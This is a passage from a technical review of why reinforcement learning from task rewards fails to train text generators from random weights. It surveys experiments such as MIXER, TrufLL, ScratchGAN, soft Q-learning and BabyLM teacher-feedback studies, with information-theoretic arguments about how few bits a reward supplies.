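which is the largest number of bits that one result can carry on average. It equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits at p = 10⁻⁶, where the result is almost always a failure that anyone could have predicted.

A supervised example avoids this problem because it gives the model the correct token whether or not the model would have guessed it. If the model considers 50,000 tokens equally likely, each correct token provides log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits of information, and the five-token answer provides 78. A successful rollout also provides 78 bits, since it identifies the same answer, but only one in 3 × 10²³ rollouts succeeds, so the average is about 2.5 × 10⁻²² bits per rollout.

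Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, explain why the text of a rollout adds no information about what the task rewards. The policy wrote the text y, so the ∇log π(y) in each update depends only on the policy and on chance. All the information about what the task rewards must come from the factor that multiplies ∇log π(y), and a pass/fail reward provides at most one bit per rollout. If the starting policy never earns a reward, its rollouts provide zero bits.

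They tested a consequence of this argument with LoRA, a method that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. If RL provides so little information, a few additional weights should be enough to hold it. Their maths training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits. Training the smallest LoRA they tried, which added three million weights to a model with eight billion, worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a small set of weights might be enough for other reasons.

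By the same count, R1-Zero's RL stage provided at most 5.3 million bits. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which contain nearly three million times as much information at Schulman's rough figure of one bit per token. This overstates what a model has to learn, since it is the number of bits needed to memorise the text. But even if a random policy needed only a million bits to learn to write simple sentences, it would need at least a million rollouts at p = 0.5, and about 47 billion if p stayed at 10⁻⁶.

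Toby Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, counts bits per token instead of per rollout. He estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 for most of the run. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before they receive a reward, so RL provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. A long agent task can take a million tokens. Ord concludes that switching to RL reduces the information available from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

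That comparison assumes a success rate near 50%, where a reward provides the most information. A model with random weights succeeds far less often, and the loss from its low success rate multiplies the loss from long rollouts. With a success rate of p = 10⁻⁶ and rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the reward provides at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹ bits per token. Tasks with short answers avoid the loss from length, which is one reason to use them with a random model.

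### The cost of generating text

RL also has to produce its own training text. In pretraining the whole text already exists, so a transformer can compute its predictions for all positions at once. During generation, the network has to run again for every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that the number of steps that must happen one after another grows in proportion to the number of tokens, T, for generation, but does not depend on T for scoring a finished text or training on it.

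Generating text adds a modest amount of arithmetic to training. By Schulman's count, computing the gradient takes twice as much work as computing the predictions, so supervised training on a token takes three times the work of prediction alone. Generating the token first adds about one more unit of that work. Hardware does this extra work much less efficiently, because it must load the model's weights from memory for each new token and then does little arithmetic with them. Generating many texts together lets them share each load, but *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that the benefit levels off as the batch grows, and memory may run out before then.

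*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that generation took 65–72% of each RL step in two training set-ups. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. For a model with 32 billion parameters, generating one batch can take 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026). The update has to wait for the longest outputs to finish.

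The program also has to generate new rollouts as the policy changes, whereas a human text stays usable throughout training. A random policy makes these rollouts long because it rarely draws the end token. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it does so about once in 50,000 tokens, so the program spends compute generating nearly every rollout up to the length limit.

These factors are still small compared with 1/p. Making generation ten times faster would cut the wait for the five-token answer from ten billion years to one billion.

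### Are a few bits enough?

RL on pretrained models works far better than a count of bits would suggest. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, points out that RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. It argues that the bits differ in value, because most of the information in a text concerns details like exact word choice, which hardly matter for any particular task, whereas the reward is entirely about success. Ord similarly concedes that pretraining spends much of its capacity on text of little value, such as hastily written online comments. He adds that the counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning.

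This is a plausible account of fine-tuning. A pretrained model that solves a problem one time in ten may need only a small change to solve it reliably, and a few thousand relevant bits could be enough to specify that change.

The post argues that if information were what mattered, supervised training on a model's own successful outputs should beat RL, because the supervised loss covers every token. It reports that supervised training does worse. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself. By Schulman's argument, they contain no information about the task beyond the fact that the output succeeded, so both methods learn from about the same few bits. The difference in results must come from something else, perhaps RL's use of failures to lower the probability of bad outputs.

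Evidence on how RL scales is also limited. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that matching the gain from 100 times more computing when the model answers questions typically takes 10,000 times more computing for RL. The research group Epoch AI (2026) replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the data on RL scaling is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both discuss pretrained models.

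The blog post agrees with the pessimists about random models. Learning language takes a great many bits, and the post says that RL cannot supply them from scratch and that pretraining must first bring the success rate to a reasonable level. A task-relevant bit is valuable when the model needs only a few, but a network with random weights needs many, and its success rate is so low that it receives far less than one bit per rollout.

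Schulman notes that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods. Other RL algorithms also learn to predict what they observe, so they could learn more from each attempt. But a text generator with a fixed checker has little to observe beyond its own output, because it receives only the prompt and the score. If people wrote the prompts, learning to predict them would be small-scale pretraining.

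## What happened when text generators were trained from scratch on a task reward?

Researchers have seldom tried to teach a randomly initialised network to write from reward alone, and plain RL failed in the main attempts with vocabularies of about 10,000 words or more. The runs that succeeded had a language prior, either because the network had learned to imitate human text or because a pretrained model limited which words it could use.

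### MIXER: imitation first, then reward

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) trained small networks to write news headlines, translate German into English and caption images. Such networks usually learn by predicting the next word of a human text, so they never practise continuing from their own words, and one early mistake can lead to others. RL avoids this problem because the network writes a whole output before it receives a score. In this paper, the score measured how many short word sequences the output shared with a human-written one.

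Starting from random weights, REINFORCE never converged in a reasonable time on any of the three tasks, so Ranzato and colleagues left it out of their results. They attributed this to the number of possible outputs, since the vocabulary had around 10,000 words and an output was typically 10 to 30 words long. They also compared perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. A random network's perplexity is close to its vocabulary size, whereas a good language model trained on one of their datasets had a perplexity of 50. Over ten words, that means choosing among about 10⁴⁰ texts for the random network and about 10¹⁷ for the trained model.

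MIXER first trains the network to imitate human-written outputs. The network then starts writing the last few words of each output itself and learns from them through REINFORCE, while still learning the earlier words by imitation. The part trained with REINFORCE typically started at two or three words and grew by the same number at each stage until it covered the whole output. With three-word steps, the network would write the last three words of a 15-word headline, then the last six, and all 15 by the fifth stage.

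Compared with imitation alone, MIXER raised the score from 13.0 to 16.2 on headline generation, from 17.7 to 20.7 on translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 on captioning. Most of the ability therefore came from imitation. Mixing the two kinds of training without the gradual schedule was not enough for a randomly initialized network to start learning. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) later reported that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of this schedule and to settings such as the learning rate.

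### TrufLL: writing questions about images

Martin and colleagues tried to train a text generator without imitation. Their method, TrufLL (truncated reinforcement learning for language), trains a policy to write questions about images. The policy receives an image and a target answer, such as a photograph of a cat and the word "black", and writes a question. A separate question-answering model then answers the question from the image. The policy earns a reward if this answer matches the target, so "What color is the cat?" should earn the reward.

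Martin and colleagues used two datasets. CLEVR contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects such as cubes and cylinders, and its questions have a vocabulary of 86 words. VQAv2 contains photographs and has a vocabulary of 14,810 words. On CLEVR, the reward was 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. On VQAv2, the policy also received partial credit if the target was among the question-answering model's ten most likely answers, with more credit the higher it ranked.

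The policy was a small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time and carries a summary of it forward. It started with random weights, but pretrained vision networks supplied its description of the image. PPO trained it for 50,000 questions on CLEVR and 100,000 on VQAv2.

What sets TrufLL apart is a filter on the vocabulary. Before the policy chooses each word, a pretrained language model reads the question so far and removes the words that it considers unlikely. The remaining vocabulary is

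V⁻ = {w in V : g(w | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) = 1}

where g is 1 for words that pass the filter and 0 for all others. The program rescales the policy's own probabilities for the allowed words so that they sum to one, and draws the next word from them. After "What is the", a filter would remove "run" but might keep "car" even if the picture contains no car, because the language model cannot see the picture. The policy has to learn from the reward which of the allowed words fit the image and the target answer.

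The researchers tried four versions of g:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable words.
- A probability threshold keeps every word with a probability above α.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of words whose total probability exceeds p.
- Sampling draws k words from the language model, with repeats allowed, and keeps the words it drew.

The main results use the threshold. On CLEVR, a threshold of 0.05 left an average of 3 to 4.5 words to choose from at each step. With 3.3 words instead of 86, the number of possible 20-word questions falls from about 5 × 10³⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁰. On VQAv2, the threshold for GPT-2 was 0.0075, which leaves at most 133 of the 14,810 words at each step.

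They also compared two sources for the filter. The task filter was a language model trained on the dataset's own questions. The general filter was GPT-2 for VQAv2 and, for CLEVR, a small network trained on two other datasets that use the same 86 words.

The table gives the share of test questions for which the question-answering model's top answer was the target.

| Training | CLEVR | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|
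| Imitation of the dataset's questions | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Imitation, then RL | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| RL from random weights | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| RL from random weights, KL penalty towards the task model | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RL from random weights, KL penalty towards the general model | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| TrufLL with the task filter | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| TrufLL with the general filter | 0.48 | 0.34 |

With a filter, RL from random weights beat imitation followed by RL on CLEVR and came fairly close to it on VQAv2. Without a filter, it failed almost completely on VQAv2. Martin and colleagues had tried a wide range of settings, including eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.05, so poor settings probably don't explain the failure.

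### Why plain RL scored 0.17 on CLEVR

The question-answering model gives an answer to any string, even a meaningless one, so the policy could match the target answer without writing a proper question. CLEVR has only 28 possible answers, so a uniform guess would match about 4% of the time. A score of 0.17 therefore doesn't mean that the policy had learned to write 17% of its questions properly. For one picture with the target answer "small", it produced a string that began "size sphere small blue or a yellow green large else".

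The policy did better than that, so it probably learned something. It could see the target answer and may have learned to mention the right kind of property. If a jumble of words that starts with "size" makes the question-answering model name a size, the answer will be right about half the time, because CLEVR objects are either small or large. The policy could raise its reward this way without learning any grammar.

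VQAv2 has 3,149 possible answers and a far larger vocabulary, so lucky matches are much rarer. In the published samples, the policy answered nearly every image with "Amazing" repeated, and one with "noodles noodles noodles noodles noodles". Its ten most frequent words took up nearly all of its probability, compared with 26% on CLEVR. Training had therefore changed the random initial policy a lot without bringing its output closer to language. One possible cause is that every word in an output gets the same multiplier, so if an output that repeats a word happens to earn some reward, the update raises that word's probability once for each repetition.

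### Why a KL penalty did not help

A KL penalty towards a pretrained language model might give a random policy some grammar, and Martin and colleagues tried this with both language models. On CLEVR, the penalty made the wording more like that of human questions but did not improve the score. On VQAv2, a penalty towards GPT-2 left the score at 0.01, with outputs such as "The the first time is a bit of the way". A penalty towards the model trained on VQAv2's own questions raised the score to 0.11.

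On VQAv2, that policy shared more word sequences with human questions than either version of TrufLL did, but its questions got the target answer only a third as often. It wrote "What color is their hat of the fingers of this?" about a black cat. A policy that copies a language model that cannot see the image learns how questions are worded without learning which question to ask. The reward stayed low during training for both policies trained with a penalty.

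The filter uses the same language models to make every rollout fairly plausible from the start, so some rollouts earn a reward immediately. It also lets the policy give any allowed word a high probability, whereas a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the language model's probabilities whenever the reward moves it away. This difference probably explains much of the gap, although the experiments don't isolate it.

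### What TrufLL learned, and what the filter supplied

TrufLL's questions were often well formed but poorly suited to the image. In a study, 53 participants compared pairs of questions written for VQAv2. They preferred the language of TrufLL with GPT-2 to that of the imitation-trained policy 47% of the time, but chose TrufLL's question as the better fit for the image and answer only 23% of the time.

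Judging by the samples, the policy may have learned mainly which type of question goes with which type of answer. TrufLL with GPT-2 wrote "What was that?" for two pictures, one with the target answer "horse" and the other with "helmet". It asked "What color can these cats look like in real life?" when the target was "black". Questions like these can earn a reward if the question-answering model picks out the most obvious thing in the picture.

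The choice of filter affected the language more than the score. With the general filter on CLEVR, keeping the ten most probable words gave the highest score, 0.52, but a perplexity of 151 under the same language model. The other three filters scored between 0.41 and 0.48, with perplexities of about 3. The top-ten filter keeps ten words even where only one or two make sense, so the policy can pick an odd word if it helps earn the reward.

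The filter was still in place during these tests, so the scores reflect both the policy and the language model. To test the policy alone, Martin and colleagues trained another version that let them remove the filter at test time. The filtered policy still wrote the training questions, but the update corrected for the difference between its probabilities and the unfiltered policy's. Removing the task filter lowered the CLEVR score only from 0.56 to 0.50. The unfiltered policy gave 96% of its probability to words that the filter would have allowed, so it had largely learned the filter's restrictions.

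On VQAv2, removing the filter cut the score from 0.35 to 0.07, and the policy gave only 8% of its probability to allowed words. It had learned to choose between words that passed the filter, but training had never sampled most of the roughly 14,000 others, so it had done little to make them unlikely. Adding a KL penalty raised the share to 71% and the score to 0.12. At 71% per word, a ten-word question would still contain a forbidden word about 97% of the time. When GPT-2 was the filter, removing it cut the score from 0.34 to 0.09.

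The policy therefore never learned to write English with the full vocabulary, and GPT-2 continued to supply much of the grammar. The researchers also put 100 questions from VQAv2 in GPT-2's prompt to show it what a question looked like. *Learning Natural Language Generation with Truncated Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Quispe et al., 2022), the conference version of the paper, dropped "from scratch" from the title and described the policy as learning "without a supervised learning phase". This is more accurate because it doesn't suggest that the whole system started from nothing.

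Combining imitation with filtering gave mixed results. On CLEVR, TrufLL reached 0.61, the best score in the paper, when its policy had first learned from the dataset's questions. On VQAv2, the same combination scored 0.33, while imitation followed by ordinary RL scored 0.41.

### Learning from a teacher model

Later researchers have mostly replaced the task reward with feedback from a teacher, a pretrained language model that rates or corrects a smaller student model. The idea comes from how children learn to speak, by talking with adults as well as by listening. In all the experiments below, the student also trained on text.

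*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) came closest to starting with RL. Its student model had GPT-2's architecture but started from random weights, and RL began almost immediately. But three of every four updates were ordinary next-token prediction on human text, taken from either a collection of books or the BabyLM corpus, which has just under 100 million words and includes a lot of transcribed speech.

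In the remaining updates, the student saw the first five tokens of a real sentence and completed it. A teacher, which had the same design and had already trained on the corpus for 100,000 steps, completed the same sentence. Ma and colleagues then used LLaMA-2-7B, a much larger pretrained model, to estimate how far into training a model usually is when it writes text of that quality. If the estimate was step n̂ and the student was at step n, the reward was

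r = log(n̂/n)

A student would get a positive reward for writing at step 500 as models usually do at step 5,000, but a negative reward for still writing that way at step 50,000. PPO trained the student on both its own completions and the teacher's, so part of the RL was a form of imitation.

The researchers measured how quickly the student learned individual words. For common words in the BabyLM corpus, the student's predictions reached half of their eventual improvement after about 125 steps, compared with about 870 for a student that only predicted text. The student needed about 400 steps with only the teacher's completions and about 790 with only its own, which is the closest of these runs to ordinary RL. On the book collection, RL on only the student's own completions was slightly slower than text prediction.

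RL on the student's own writing was of some use, because a student that spent a quarter of its updates on it learned about as fast as one that spent them all on text prediction. But the large gain required the teacher's sentences, and it was temporary. All the students ended with similar vocabularies, and after fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, the student with a teacher averaged 67.5, compared with 67.2 for text prediction alone. When Ma and colleagues gave RL half of the updates, training became unstable and the final results were poor.

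The faster start seems to have depended on the reward, which indicated which completions to learn from. When the researchers trained a student to predict both sets of completions as ordinary text, without rewards, it learned at almost the same rate as the student that used only the corpus. In earlier work by Nikolaus and Fourtassi, by contrast, adding RL from the start made learning worse. Ma and colleagues suspect that the reward in that work, which measured word overlap, was less informative.

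### The BabyLM interaction track

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the number a child might hear. In 2025 it added an interaction track, in which a teacher could score or correct a student's writing. The student could read at most 100 million different words, including any the teacher wrote, and could write at most 100 million of its own (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

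*BabyLM Turns 3* (2025), the call for entries, describes two examples from the organisers, both of which relied heavily on text. One applied PPO to models already pretrained on the BabyLM corpus. In the other, the teacher corrected the student's continuations of passages from the corpus. The student made seven passes over the corrected passages by next-token prediction, then two passes of training to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

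Other researchers also added feedback after pretraining. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) used preference training to improve the conversation of models already pretrained on the 100-million-word corpus. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) applied PPO, with four rewards, to a small model pretrained on dialogue. The RL stage used an estimated three to ten million tokens of prompts and teacher responses, but this was not enough to make the model communicate well.

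Entries that learned only from text generally scored higher than interaction entries, in which a teacher could adapt its feedback to the student. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no interaction entry beat the entries in the main text track. The organisers also received too few interaction entries to justify a separate track, so they merged it into the text tracks for 2026. The new rules allow a student up to 100 million numerical rewards.

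*Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), the RL entry that won in 2025, also shows how much text its student model needed before RL. The team pretrained a student with GPT-2's architecture and saved copies after between 20 million and 900 million words of training, counting repeated passes over the same text. They then used PPO to train each copy to continue a fixed fairy-tale opening. The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, gave each story from 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these points with a length bonus worth up to 29% of the maximum, and a KL penalty kept the student close to its pretrained version.

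After RL, the copy pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than the 500-million-word copy had before RL. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that one million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of pretraining. This comparison makes RL look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the one million apparently counts only the teacher's three scores per story and leaves out the 331,200 stories of up to 100 tokens that each copy wrote. The gain was also in the scores that RL had trained the student to raise. On most of the competition's language tests, RL made little difference to the 900-million-word copy, although its accuracy at tracking objects in a text rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

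The copy pretrained on 20 million words received almost no points from the teacher, before or after RL. Its stories became longer because it had learned to collect the length bonus, which any string of words can earn, but its writing remained too poor for the teacher's scores to guide it.

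## Does a reward computed from human text remove the difficulty?

A reward computed from human text removes the difficulty if the text guides the network's choice of individual words, but not if it is only used to score finished outputs. Ranzato and colleagues scored outputs by comparing them with human-written headlines and translations, and plain REINFORCE still failed when training started from random weights. Several later methods did train text generators from random weights, but they all used human text for more than a final score, which gave the network much of what supervised training would have.

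### Supervised training as a special case of RL

Next-token prediction can be written as RL with outputs that are one token long, as Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show. Let x be the token that actually comes next in a human text. The rule from calculus behind the policy gradient gives

∇log π(x) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and r(a) is 1/π(x) if a is the true token and 0 otherwise. The left side is the supervised gradient, and the right side is a policy gradient. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would draw the true token once in 50,000 attempts and receive a reward of 50,000 for it, so the average update is full-sized however unlikely the token is. de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, give the same result for whole sentences.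 There the reward is the sentence's probability in human writing divided by its probability under the policy.

A reward computed from human text would not remove the difficulty for a program that had to find the true token by sampling, because the program would still almost never draw that token. Supervised training takes the token from the text instead.

### Softmax policy gradient

In *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, Ding and Soricut (2017) set out to train models to write headlines and captions using RL without a warm start. Their method needs a human-written reference for every input, just as supervised training does. The reward R(z) measures how many sequences of one, two and three words the output z shares with the reference.

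Ordinary RL maximises E[R(z)]. Softmax policy gradient instead maximises

log E[exp(R(z))]

and its gradient is

Σ q(z) ∇log π(z), where q(z) ∝ π(z) exp(R(z))

The network therefore learns to imitate outputs drawn from q, which combines the policy's existing output probabilities with the reward. q has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current policy as the reference model.

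The new objective does little by itself. Suppose that one output is correct and earns a reward of w, while all others earn 0, and that the policy writes the correct one with probability p. The gradient is then the supervised gradient, ∇log p, multiplied by

p(eʷ − 1) / (1 + p(eʷ − 1))

When w = 1 and p is tiny, this factor is about 1.7p, hardly better than the factor of p in ordinary RL. It approaches 1, which corresponds to a full supervised step, only when eʷ is much larger than 1/p. Even then, the program has to sample from q, and if it does this by drawing texts from the policy until a good one appears, it faces the original search again.

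Ding and Soricut avoid this search by dividing the reward among the words. The reward increment of the word at position t is the amount by which it raises the score of the text so far:

Δr(t) = R(z₁ … zₜ) − R(z₁ … zₜ₋₁)

The program draws each word with a probability proportional to π(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁) exp(Δr(t)). This only approximates q, because it accounts for the immediate gain from a word but not for what may follow. It takes little computation, however, since all words missing from the reference have the same increment. Before writing each word, the program compares the current text with the reference to determine which words would raise the score.

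The increments are too small to have much effect without a weight. The score cannot exceed 1, so an increment multiplies a word's probability by at most e, or about 2.7. With the 8,854-word vocabulary of the captioning task, a random network would still almost never write the right word. A larger weight solves this, but the best weight would change from word to word and during training. Ding and Soricut therefore set the weight at random for each word, to 0 with probability p_drop and to 10,000 otherwise. The program in effect picks the word with the largest increment when the weight is 10,000, and leaves the choice to the policy when it is 0.

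Their example uses the reference caption "a man is sitting in the park". The large weight applies to the first three words, so the program writes "a man is". At the fourth word the weight is 0, and the policy writes "in". The large weight then applies again, and the program picks "the" because "in the" occurs in the reference, even though the reference's fifth word is "in". The network therefore learns how to continue after departing from the reference, which it never learns from ordinary supervised training.

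The program updates the network only on words picked with the reference's help, because words that the policy picks alone contribute nothing to the average gradient. Subtracting a baseline leaves that gradient unchanged for the same reason.

If p_drop is 0, the large weight always applies, so the output is the reference itself and the method becomes maximum likelihood, which is ordinary supervised training. If the weight instead shrinks towards zero for every word, the method becomes a plain policy gradient. Ding and Soricut tried this and could neither train a meaningful model from random initialization nor improve one that had already had supervised training.

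The table compares supervised training with different values of p_drop. The headline scores measure overlap with human headlines on two test sets, and the caption score measures agreement with several human captions.

| Training | Headlines, Gigaword | Headlines, DUC-2004 | Captions, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.2 | 22.6 | 0.94 |
| p_drop = 0.2 | 36.6 | 23.5 | 0.98 |
| p_drop = 0.4 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 1.00 |
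| p_drop = 0.6 | 37.4 | 24.1 | 1.01 |
| p_drop = 0.8 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 1.00 |

The method beat supervised training on all three tests and needed about as many training steps. Part of the gain may come from a penalty for immediately repeating a word, which applied during both training and testing. Even at p_drop = 0.8, the program took an average of three words from the reference for each 15-word output, which was enough for a randomly initialized network to start learning.

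A checker for maths answers could not give this kind of help because it returns nothing until the answer is complete. Every increment in reward before then is zero, so the program has no basis for choosing one first word over another.

### Soft Q-learning

Guo, Tan and colleagues also trained a text generator from random weights in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021). A token's Q-value is the reward the policy can expect if it writes that token next and then continues. The method treats the network's raw scores for the next token as Q-values. It is "soft" because the objective adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward.

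The best policy under this objective satisfies an equation for every text y and every position t in it. Without discounting of later rewards, the equation is

V(t) = R(y) − [log π(yₜ | …) + … + log π(y_T | …)]

Here R(y) is the reward for the finished text, y_T is its last token, and V(t) is the value of the text before position t, which the program calculates from the Q-values there. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides.

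This equation, path consistency, applies to any text, so soft Q-learning can also learn from human references, while the basic policy gradient needs texts that the current policy has just written. Soft Q-learning is more stable than ordinary Q-learning for text because the final reward enters the equation directly at every position. In ordinary Q-learning, the training target at each position comes from the network's own estimate for the next one, and those estimates are poor when all the rewards before the end are zero. In a separate experiment, a model trained with a version that compared only neighbouring positions collapsed into writing a single token.

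The test from random weights used E2E, a dataset for turning structured facts about restaurants into sentences. The reward was BLEU, which measures overlap with the human reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Supervised training scored 41.75 on the test set, and soft Q-learning scored 41.70. A policy gradient from random weights scored 0.00 with the same reward. Combining supervised training with a policy gradient raised the score to 42.26, but this method tended to collapse when the reward was poorly scaled. Soft Q-learning tolerated poor scaling much better.

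The zero again shows that a score based on references is not enough. Soft Q-learning, which could also train on the references themselves, matched supervised training. The experiment did not include soft Q-learning without training on the references, so it cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the new objective.

The reward helped more when the human text was poor. Guo and colleagues trained models to write a sentence that follows logically from a given one, using 50,000 examples, in many of which the second sentence did not follow from the first. A classifier judged that 80% of the sentences followed when the model was trained by imitation, and 96% when it was trained with soft Q-learning. The reward included that kind of judgement and a GPT-2 score for the language, so it could favour the better examples while the network learned to write from the text.

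### ScratchGAN

ScratchGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) built by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, comes closer to learning by trial and error, because its generator trains only on sentences it has written itself. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those sentences from real ones and provides the generator's reward. The discriminator trained on about 300,000 news sentences in one experiment and almost four million Wikipedia sentences in another.

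Earlier GANs for text relied on supervised pretraining. A discriminator that judges only whole sentences gives a random generator no useful feedback, because it easily recognises every sentence as fake. ScratchGAN's discriminator gives a judgement after each word, and the reward is

r = 2D − 1

where D is the probability it assigns to the text so far being real. The generator learns from these rewards through REINFORCE, with later rewards counting for less. In the best settings for news, each further word reduced a reward's weight to 23% of its previous value, so a reward two words later counted for only about 5%. The generator was therefore learning mostly from a judgement of each word in its context.

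Larger batches brought the biggest improvement. Each update of the news model used 512 sentences of up to 50 words, enough for a random generator to try each of the about 5,700 words in its vocabulary four or five times. With a reward for every word, it could soon learn which words were common. The researchers also used regularisation, which stopped the discriminator from memorising the real sentences, and added GloVe word vectors, which another team had computed from a large body of text. None of 50 repeated runs collapsed.

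On news, ScratchGAN reached a perplexity of 154, compared with 5,725 for a random model and 42 for supervised training. Perplexity favours supervised training, which directly minimises it. ScratchGAN did slightly better than the supervised model on a measure that compares the meanings of generated and real sentences as a group. ScratchGAN's grammar was still poor, as in "Paul have got a fine since the last 24 game". *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, attributes ScratchGAN's realistic-looking samples to heavy use of engineering tricks, including the per-word rewards.

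### Rewards for predicting a corpus

Three methods from 2025 apply RL to the kind of text normally used for pretraining. The model writes out reasoning and then predicts what comes next, and the reward depends on the real continuation. All three methods start with pretrained models, although their names suggest an alternative to pretraining.

| Method | Starting model | Reward | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
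| Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, already trained to reason | 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly | 68.9 to 71.1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning |
| RLP | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | How much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the next token | 30.3 to 36.0 on average across maths and science tests |
| Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data (RLPT) | Qwen3-4B-Base, after supervised training on instructions | 1 if the predicted sentence has the right meaning | 59.7 to 64.8 on MMLU-Pro |

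Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced RPT and used it to train a model on 4,428 competition maths problems with their solutions, using only tokens that were hard to predict. For each token, the model made eight attempts, each up to about 8,000 tokens long. Before RPT, on the easiest of three sets of test tokens, the model was right 41.6% of the time when it predicted directly but only 3.3% when it reasoned first. RPT raised accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Most of that rise recovered accuracy the model already had without reasoning, and the gain over direct prediction was 3.5 percentage points. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they started with a reasoning model and had not yet tried an ordinary base model.

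This choice also drew criticism from Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, who argue that it leaves unclear whether RPT helps base models. Their own reward is

r = log π(x | context, reasoning) − log π̄(x | context)

where x is the real next token and π̄ is a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Reasoning that doubles the token's probability earns about 0.69. Because the reward is a matter of degree, the model can learn even when none of its guesses would be exactly right. Further ordinary pretraining on the same text raised the average score only to 30.9, compared with 36.0 for RLP.

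A graded reward would not make RLP suitable for a randomly initialized network. RLP's updates change the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not include the usual next-token loss. A randomly initialized network would write meaningless reasoning, and the updates would not directly teach it to predict the text.

RLPT needed a supervised stage between pretraining and RL. Li and colleagues first trained their models on example instructions because the models had to be able to follow the request before they could attempt a prediction. This stage raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 30.6 to 77.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and RL then raised it to 80.8. Much of the first gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Before the supervised stage, Llama-3.2-3B-Base scored 4.2, far below the roughly 25 expected from random guessing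 among four options.

If a model started from random weights, a right-or-wrong reward for the next token would bring back the search problem, even if the model skipped the reasoning. Showing that reward can replace pretraining on text would require training a model successfully from random weights, and none of these three methods does that.

### Pretraining with RL methods from random weights

Some recent work starts from random weights but bases the reward on how well the network predicts human text. Wu, Wang and colleagues pretrained models with one to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using modified versions of the 1/π(x) reward. Some versions changed the size of the reward for the true token, and others gave small rewards or penalties for wrong tokens. The models reached similar perplexities, but those trained with a larger reward for the true token did better after later RL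 on maths. In every version, the right token at each position still came from the corpus.

Evolution strategies depart further from ordinary pretraining because they don't need the gradient of the loss. They make many copies of a network, add a small random change to each copy's weights, and score each copy. They then move the original weights by an average of the changes, each multiplied by its copy's score. The formula is the same as REINFORCE's, except that the random choices are changes to weights instead of tokens.

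Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, make this much faster with EGGROLL, a method that builds each random change from two thin matrices. They used it to train a small recurrent network from random weights to predict text one character at a time, and scored each copy of the network by its loss on the text. Every copy gives the real next character some probability, so copies with different weights receive different scores from the first step. A right-or-wrong reward for whole answers would give nearly every copy of a random network a score of zero.

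The best run reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by plain gradient descent on batches of the same size. A uniform guess would score 8, and large pretrained models score about 1. The transformer was a weak baseline, since researchers normally train transformers with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. The best run used 1,048,576 copies per update and about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. With only two copies, the results were much worse.

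The number of copies matters because each score provides only one number, while the gradient has a component for every weight. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the error for a matrix with m rows and n columns when the score changes linearly with the weights. With N random changes, each tried in both directions, the average squared error is κ/N times the squared length of the gradient, where

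κ = mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

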